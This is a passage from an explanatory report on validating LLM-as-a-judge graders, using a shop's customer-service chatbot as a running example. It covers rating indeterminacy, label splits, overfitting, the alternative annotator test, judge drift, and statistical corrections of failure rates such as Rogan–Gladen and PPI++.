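The effect of context is harder to isolate, because researchers usually give the judge and the people the same material. Han and colleagues' judges did well when they had the correct answer, but the study didn't test them without it. A missing fact can make agreement impossible, as the missing opening hours did in the coffee-machine session, but graders who have every fact can still disagree about what the rule means. In the Thai exam, every examiner had the same four documents, and they still split over the case that the documents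 didn't cover.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Thai examiners and the *MA-Bench* planners were professionals but agreed poorly, while the two raters without clinical training agreed well on the psychosis criteria. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that lay raters are more consistent. They may agree more when they follow the written criteria literally and don't know the exceptions an expert would consider.

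Experts matter because they are more likely to be right about things the written criteria leave out. If the shop hired people online to label its sessions, both they and the judge might treat "can someone sort this out?" as an ordinary request for help. The head of customer service might know that customers who write this nearly always want to talk to a person. Kappa would be higher with the online labels, but the shop would end up with a worse judge because it would miss these requests.

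Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a model judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy because, on a yes/no question, any verdict does so whenever the experts are split.

Stronger models tend to be better judges, but not always. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The scores of GPT-6 Astra, the newest judge in any of these studies, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. Weaker models had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. Even with a correlation of 0.59, a model and the experts can still disagree considerably about individual ideas.

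In other studies, a newer or more capable model did worse. Claude Opus 5 came last of the three judges on *MA-Bench*, and the chat version of GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B in Han and colleagues' comparison. The shop should therefore try two or three models on its own labelled sessions before paying for the strongest one.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All of these comparisons treat one verdict per output as correct. The disputed Thai answers have no single correct verdict, and neither did "I've had enough of this bot" until the shop made a rule for it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such cases affect the choice of judge. *Rating indeterminacy* means that a criterion allows several interpretations and a rater could reasonably give more than one verdict.

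Raters usually have to pick a single verdict, a method called *forced choice*. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable, and they call the selected verdicts a *response set*. For a pass/fail criterion, the possible sets are pass, fail, and both.

Making graders choose pass or fail hides the difference between a clear pass and a case that could go either way. Two managers might both think that either verdict on a session is reasonable, but when they have to choose, one gives the assistant the benefit of the doubt and the other doesn't. Their labels then differ even though they agree about the session. Models also have habits for deciding close cases, and these may differ from people's. A model judge's measured agreement with the managers can therefore depend partly on whether it breaks ties the way they do.

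Suppose the shop tests two judges on 100 sessions before making that rule. The managers consider 60 of them clear passes and 20 clear failures. In the other 20, the customer complained about the bot without asking for anyone else, and the managers think either verdict is reasonable. When forced to choose, they pass all 20.

Judge A grades every clear session correctly. It rates the 20 unclear sessions as ones that could go either way, but fails them when forced to choose. Judge B passes all 20 without rating any as unclear, and also passes four of the clear failures.

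| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the managers' forced verdicts | 80% | 96% |
| Youden's J from the forced verdicts | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with the managers' response sets | 100% | 76% |
| Sessions found, of the 40 that a manager could reasonably fail | 40 | 16 |

Judge B did better on both forced-choice measures, mainly because it broke ties the way the managers did. But if the shop wants someone to reread every session that a manager could reasonably fail, judge A is the better choice because it finds all 40, while judge B misses 24.

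Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse in use than judges chosen with response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated part of the human data, varying how often people who gave one verdict would also have accepted the other. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until that rate reached about 20% to 30%.

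They first recommend removing the ambiguity by telling raters what to do with unclear cases, for example by adding a precisely defined "maybe" label. This label should be separate from the "cannot tell" label for missing evidence.

Where the ambiguity can't be removed, they recommend collecting response sets, which list every verdict a rater would accept, and comparing how often people and the judge accept each one. If three of four managers would accept a fail and the judge accepts it in five of ten runs, the shares are 0.75 and 0.50. The difference is 0.25, or 0.0625 when squared. The judge with the lowest average squared difference is the best match. A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to start again, because in the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 outputs corrected most of the problem.

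For the handoff criterion, the shop is entitled to set a single standard. It only needs to know which verdict its policy requires, even if other verdicts would be reasonable in general. Once it adopts the rule that a complaint alone doesn't count as a request, the 20 unclear sessions are passes, and judge A's verdicts on them are mistakes.

That still doesn't make judge B the better choice. The shop should add the new rule to both prompts and rerun the test. Judge A's only mistakes were on sessions the rule now covers, so it may make none this time, but the rule doesn't address the four clear failures that judge B missed.

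The reply works less well when the shop wants to know how customers will react. The shop can decide what counts as a request, but whether an apology sounds sincere depends on the customers who receive it. If half of them would find it cold, a single label won't show that. A standard also resolves only the cases somebody has thought about. The Thai Bar Council could end its examiners' dispute by adding a line about missing citations to the marking rules. Until it does, a judge chosen to match the panel will apply the lenient reading to every candidate, even though nobody with the authority to choose that reading has done so.

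## Keeping, correcting or revising a judge

Published agreement figures don't show whether the shop's own judge is good enough. The shop has to test the judge on its own sessions, and then keep it, revise it, correct the failure rates it reports, or go back to human grading. The order matters because a team that has used a set of labels to improve a judge can't use the same labels to measure how good it is.

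### Splitting the labels

The current guide on hamel.dev recommends labelling 100 to 200 outputs for each kind of failure and dividing them into three sets:

| Set | Share of the labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10–20% | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40–45% | Repeated comparisons with the human labels while the team revises the judge |
| Test | 40–45% | One final check |

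Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. With 30 of each in both sets, the team needs 120 labeled outputs, or 133 to 150 including the training examples. With 50 of each, it needs more than 220 in total. The shop's 200 random sessions contain only 20 failures, and eight or nine of those would land in the test set, so the shop has to collect more failures deliberately.

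Related sessions belong in the same set. If one customer wrote three times about the same kettle and the shop spread those sessions across the sets, the judge would seem to grade new customers' sessions better than it does.

The training examples in a judge's prompt also need to include both passes and failures. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the balance of yes and no verdicts among these examples while keeping the graded answers the same. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the measured accuracy of those answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, without improving agreement with people. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. A shop whose sessions mostly pass could easily end up with four passes and no failures in its prompt.

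The development set becomes less trustworthy each time the team uses it to choose a prompt's wording, because the team favours prompts that happen to suit those particular sessions. This is overfitting, and it can happen even if no development session appears in the prompt. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts that all have a true TPR (the share of failures caught) of 80%, and measures each on the same 40 failures. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best prompt will appear to catch about 91%.

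A judge's agreement can drop a lot on labels that weren't used to tune its prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 outputs to tune a judge's prompt and another 108 to check it. The DeepSeek model used as the judge during tuning had a weighted kappa of 0.555 on the tuning set and 0.350 on the other labels. Kimi scored 0.71 on both and was chosen as the main judge. The tuning set alone would have understated the gap between the two models.

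### Setting the requirement

Before seeing any results, the shop should decide what TPR and TNR (the share of good sessions passed) it needs. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the judge achieves. A good place to start is the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs 2 dollars of a manager's time. The table compares two judges with practically the same Youden's J on 1,000 sessions, 100 of which are failures.

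| | TPR 0.60, TNR 0.94 | TPR 0.94, TNR 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 40 | 6 |
| False alarms | 50 | 360 |
| Total cost if a missed failure costs 30 dollars | 1,300 dollars | 900 dollars |
| Total cost if a missed failure costs 10 dollars | 500 dollars | 780 dollars |

The second judge is better only if a missed failure does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Few teams know how much harm a missed failure does, so it may be easier to set limits on each kind of error directly. The limits suggested earlier, at most one missed failure in five and one false alarm in twenty good sessions, mean a TPR of at least 0.80 and a TNR of at least 0.95.

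The shop then needs to know how well a person would do. The second manager can grade part of the development set independently, and the shop can calculate this manager's TPR and TNR against the head of customer service's labels, as it does for the judge. If the second manager catches only 75% of the failures the head found, rewriting the prompt is unlikely to get a judge to 80%, and the rubric probably needs work first. If the second manager catches 95%, a judge at 80% meets the requirement but is still clearly worse than the manager.

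### Reading the disagreements and changing one thing

The shop runs the judge on the development set, reads both critiques wherever the verdicts differ, and sorts these cases by cause as described earlier. It should correct wrong labels and supply missing context before changing the prompt. According to the guide, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error, and a separate judge for each kind is easier to match with human labels.

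After that, it should change a definition, an example or the model, but only one at a time. If it changes all three and the TPR rises from 60% to 75%, it won't know which change helped, and one of them may have done harm.

The verdicts that changed are more informative than the totals. Suppose the shop adds "who can I ring?" to the prompt as an example of a request for a person. The judge now catches five failures it used to miss, but also fails four sessions in which customers only wanted the courier's phone number. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, warn that a prompt revision can fix known errors but break cases the judge used to handle well.

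### Letting software tune the prompt

Software can search for a better prompt for the judge. In GEPA, one of the best-known methods, a model reads records of the judge's mistakes and proposes revised prompts. The software keeps several candidates that do well on different groups of outputs, instead of only the one with the best average. SIMBA adds either a rule or new examples at each step. Other methods keep the instructions unchanged and search for the best set of examples. Kleinkop and colleagues also built a simple method in which a model writes six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. The software tests all twelve against the existing prompt and keeps whichever does best.

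The evidence for automated tuning is mixed. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that average alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 when software chose the examples, but on only ten samples. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) used a formal test, described below, to check whether models were good enough to replace a human rater. Open models passed in 18.8% of cases with GEPA-tuned prompts and in 19.8% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

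Kleinkop and colleagues tested repeated tuning of a judge's prompt on a task similar to the shop's, using 600 German and English online-shopping conversations. Each run covered 500 conversation turns, and the software usually retuned the prompt six times, at growing intervals. Retuning could restore a judge's accuracy after the mix of conversations changed, but no method or schedule was best in every case. The judges gave scores from 1 to 5, and the software had a human rating for every turn, which a real shop wouldn't have.

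The guide advises keeping the test set away from the software. The shop also has to choose what the software should maximise. Youden's J or the cost calculation above is safer than raw agreement, which can be high even for a prompt that passes every session.

### The final test

Once the shop has finished revising the judge, it runs the judge on the test set and compares the confidence intervals, not just the estimates, with its requirement. The shop can keep the judge if the whole interval is above the requirement, and needs to revise it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the requirement, the shop needs more labels.

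The judge in the running example caught 12 of 20 failures, and the interval for its TPR was 39% to 78%. Even the upper end is below the required 80%, so 20 failures are enough to reject the judge. Its TNR of 94% had an interval of 90% to 97%, so it may or may not meet the 95% requirement.

The recommended label counts are too small to show whether many judges meet their targets. With 50 failures in the test set, a judge has to catch at least 46 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%. With 50 passes, the lower end is only 93% even if the judge makes no mistakes, so the shop can't confirm a TNR of 95%. That would take at least 73 passes with no false alarms. Passes are easy to find, so there is little reason to label only 50.

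If the judge fails the test and the team reads the disagreements to improve the judge, the test set becomes part of the development set, and the next final test needs newly labeled outputs. A much lower score on the test set than on the development set suggests overfitting, though with samples this small the gap can also be due to chance.

### The alternative annotator test

A shop could also ask whether a judge is good enough to replace one of its human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a formal rule. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs. With three managers, it works as follows:

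1. Leave out one manager. For each session, calculate the share of the other managers whose verdict the judge matches, and the same share for the manager left out.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that manager, and how often the manager does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
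4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is higher than the manager's rate minus ε. If it is, the judge "wins" against that manager.
5. Repeat this for each manager, with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins when the tests are related.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of managers the judge wins against. If it is at least 0.5, the judge may replace a human rater.

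Suppose the judge does better than the first manager on 5 of 100 sessions, the manager does better on 8, and they tie on 87. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is 0.92 and the manager's is 0.95. The gap of 0.03 is far below an allowance of 0.2, so the judge wins the comparison (t = −4.7).

The allowance, ε, largely decides the result. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3. The allowance is largest when the human annotators are experts, so a judge gets the most leeway where the human labels are best. They justify this by the cost of experts' time, but a shop that worries more about missed injuries than about wages should choose a smaller value.

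A more serious problem is that when failures are rare, the test can favour a judge that passes everything. Each of the three managers who graded the 50 sessions earlier would do better than this judge on the five sessions they all failed. The judge would do better wherever that manager alone failed a session, and the rest would be ties. If those lone fails are spread about evenly, each manager leads by only 6 to 8 points, so with ε at 0.2 the judge beats all three. Calderon and colleagues recognise that uneven labels distort the test and offer a version that gives rare labels more weight, which the shop would need.

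Omar and colleagues, including all three people who devised the original test, have since published a successor that handles this case better. For many random resamples of the sessions, it draws three human verdicts per session, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes the test if alpha almost never falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). The judge that passes everything would lower the managers' alpha from 0.67 to about 0.29, far more than the permitted drop of 0.03. The new test also doesn't require the same people to grade every session.

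Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a step-by-step prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test, and with each model's best prompt, 95 did. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. The researchers checked the test itself on one image dataset with known correct answers. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test, though tasks with two labels need more. The researchers advise against using it when alpha among the human raters is below 0.2, because a judge that guesses at random can pass when people barely agree.

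Many shops have only one expert. For them, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the expert's labels as correct and comparing the judge with less qualified people. The shop could check whether the judge agrees more closely with the head of customer service than her support staff do. Either way, the test only compares the judge with human raters. A judge can be as good as a mediocre rater and still miss too many failures, so a judge that passes must still meet the requirements for TPR and TNR.

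### When to revise a judge that passed

The shop should apply its requirement to each criterion separately, because a high average can hide poor performance on one of them. If the judge's TPR is 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% on four criteria and 46% on injuries, the average is 84%, which looks acceptable. Performance does vary widely between criteria. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people rated ten qualities of replies to queer teenagers who wanted emotional support. All six models could replace a human rater on sensitivity, but none could on four of the other qualities.

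A judge also needs a new test when its model is replaced, even if the prompt stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judge models from two families and found a dependable gain in only one step, from a very small Qwen model to a slightly larger one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals one identical score but still wrote a specific rationale for each, so reading only the rationales would not have revealed the problem.

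Zhang and Yang suggest auditing a new version of a judge on about 200 calls before it grades anything important. If its scores have bunched together, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks outputs in a different order, the team should grade everything again. If it is only stricter or more lenient, recalculating the scores is enough. A pass/fail judge has no numerical scores to recalculate, so the shop can rerun both versions on its labelled sessions and compare their TPR and TNR.

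A judge's agreement with people can also fall without any change to its model or prompt, because the cases change. Kleinkop and colleagues call this *judge drift*. For example, if the shop starts selling medicines, customers will describe injuries in ways that no earlier session contained. hamel.dev recommends a new review of at least 100 sessions after a significant change to the product, and typically every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 sessions read each week in between. Complaints and incidents are also good reasons to review sessions. If the policy changes, the shop has to redo the affected labels before it can test anything.

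### Rubric edits that pass validation

An edit meant to improve a rubric can make a judge less accurate in the domain where people intend to use it. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper listed at an ICLR 2026 workshop, describes edits that seemed natural and kept the same criteria. The edited rubrics passed standard benchmark validation, but the judges' accuracy in the intended domain fell by up to 27.9%. The drop wasn't visible in overall figures. When researchers trained other models on the judges' preferences, those models picked up the bias too.

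The 27.9% is the worst case, and the study concerns preferences between answers rather than pass/fail verdicts. But the shop could easily make the same mistake. For example, if it tests a clearer definition of "request for a person" on 100 old sessions, most of them about late parcels, and the results don't change, the new wording might still stop the judge from recognising indirect requests from customers who have been hurt.

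After any edit to the rubric, even one that only seems to clarify it, the shop should retest the judge on recent sessions from its own product, checking each criterion and each important customer group separately. Running the old and new rubrics on a few hundred unlabelled sessions costs little, and the head of customer service can read the sessions whose verdicts changed.

### When the judge isn't the problem

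Some disagreements between the judge and human graders come from a vague rubric or a wrong label rather than from the judge. In those cases, the team should fix the rubric or the label, because changing the judge's prompt to match the old labels would make its grading worse.

Returning to human grading makes sense if the judge still misses the requirement after several rounds of revision, if nobody can settle the standard, or if there are few sessions to grade. A person at a shop with 150 sessions a month can read them all in less time than it takes to build and maintain a judge. The shop can also split the work, with the judge grading most criteria and a person reading every session that mentions an injury.

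### Correcting the failure rate

A judge with known error rates can still provide a good estimate of how often the assistant fails. Suppose the shop runs its judge on a new batch of 1,000 sessions, and the judge fails 20% of them. As shown earlier, the rate y that the judge reports depends on the true failure rate x:

y = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

Collecting the terms with x gives

y = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1) × x

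and solving for x gives

x = (y + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the judge's TPR of 0.60 and TNR of 0.944,

x = (0.20 + 0.944 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.944 − 1) = 0.144 / 0.544 = 0.265

The true failure rate is therefore about 26.5%. In 1,000 sessions, there are 265 failures, of which the judge catches 159. It also wrongly fails about 41 of the 735 good sessions, so it fails 200 sessions in total.

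This judge reports too many failures when fewer than about 12% of sessions fail, and too few when more do. So it looked slightly too strict on the first 200 sessions but is much too lenient on the new batch, though its TPR and TNR haven't changed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first posted in November 2025, apply this formula to model judges and add a confidence interval. They count a correct answer as positive, so their terms are the reverse of the ones here. In this report's terms, the standard error of x is approximately

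√( y(1 − y)/n + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/a + (1 − x)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/b ) / J

where n is the number of sessions the judge graded, a the number of human-labelled failures and b the number of human-labelled passes. With small adjustments for sample size, the shop's interval is about 16% to 41%. About 70% of the variance comes from the TPR, which the shop measured on only 20 failures. Having the judge grade another 100,000 sessions would barely narrow the interval.

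A better mix of labels would help more. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between failures and passes. For this batch, the rule gives about 80 failures and 120 passes out of 200, which would reduce the margin from about 12 points to 9.

In their simulations, the interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also removed most of the bias from win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But the intervals there were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

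The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge failed only 4% of a batch, the corrected rate would be −3%. Evaluators usually report this as 0%, but a negative result may mean that the judge now raises fewer false alarms than it did in the test.

Some teams only need to show that a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then uses a statistical test that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. This limits the chance of approving a system that fails too often.

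### When human labels alone are better

The shop could also use its 200 labels on the new batch and ignore the judge. If 26.5% of the sessions fail, the head of customer service would estimate the rate to within about 6 percentage points, half the margin of error of the corrected estimate.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better, assuming the judge grades an unlimited number of sessions. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the outputs fail, and above about 93% when one in ten fails. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

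This comparison slightly understates the value of a judge, because the shop can combine the judge's verdicts with a person's. The person grades a random sample of the new batch, and the judge grades all of it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for combining a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. Its basic form takes the judge's failure rate on the whole batch and adds the average error measured on the labelled sessions:

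x = judge's rate on the batch + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sessions)

Suppose the head grades 200 random sessions from the new batch and fails 25%, and the judge fails 19% of the same sessions. The estimate is 20% + (25% − 19%) = 26%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

x = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the batch − judge's rate on the labelled sessions)

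When λ is 0, this is the human estimate alone, and when λ is 1, it is the basic form. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Here λ is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 25.7%. If the judge is poor, λ falls towards 0 and the judge does little harm, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a J close to 0 and becomes very unstable. The gain from an ordinary judge is modest. With the error rates and the 10% failure rate in the running example, adding the judge to 200 human labels helps about as much as adding 75 more human labels.

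The labels should come from the batch itself. With the original 200 sessions, in which the head failed 10% and the judge 11%, the basic form of prediction-powered inference gives 20% + (10% − 11%) = 19%, compared with 26.5% from Rogan–Gladen. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error stays the same, but it changes when failures become more common. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains correct at any failure rate, as long as TPR and TNR stay the same.

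That assumption can fail too. For example, the shop might redesign its chat window, and the judge might then wrongly fail 15.6% of good sessions instead of 5.6%. It would fail 20% of the batch even if the true failure rate were still 10%, and both corrected rates would be far too high. Somebody has to label new sessions, because it's impossible to tell this case from a real rise in failures using the judge's verdicts alone.

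Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, developed a method for very small sets of human labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to values that are plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped the outputs by the judge's confidence.

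### One correction for two versions

Labelling sessions from every version of the assistant is expensive, so a team may want to measure TPR and TNR once and use them for all versions. With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the corrected difference between versions A and B is then

(reported rate for A − reported rate for B) / J

Applying the same correction to both versions cancels the false-alarm term and only divides the reported difference by J. This makes the difference larger but can never change its direction, so if the judge scores the worse version higher, the correction makes the mistake look bigger.

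Suppose version A fails in 10% of sessions and version B in 8%. The judge's TPR is 0.60 for both, but it wrongly fails 10% of B's good sessions because B phrases transfers in an unfamiliar way. The judge fails 11% of A's sessions and 14% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 10% and 15.5%, so B appears 5.5 points worse than A when it is actually 2 points better.

Fiedler found this in real data in May 2026. Both judges were far better at grading Qwen 2.5's biology answers than Gemma 3's. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

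| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

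Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. The uncorrected results already ranked Gemma behind, so sharing the correction didn't cause the reversal by itself. But it made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, while making the result look more rigorous. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but J was so low for Gemma that the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

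The shared correction was also misleading in mathematics, a less extreme case than biology. The two models were almost equally accurate there, and the difference in J between them was small enough to be due to chance, but the correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a gap of about one point, and its intervals included the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J, both with intervals, before correcting any comparison. An interval for the difference that excludes zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that assuming shared rates is safe. The shop would therefore need to label a random sample from each version, which would also provide the labelled data PPI++ requires. If J is close to zero for either version, no formula can correct the comparison, and a person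 should grade both.
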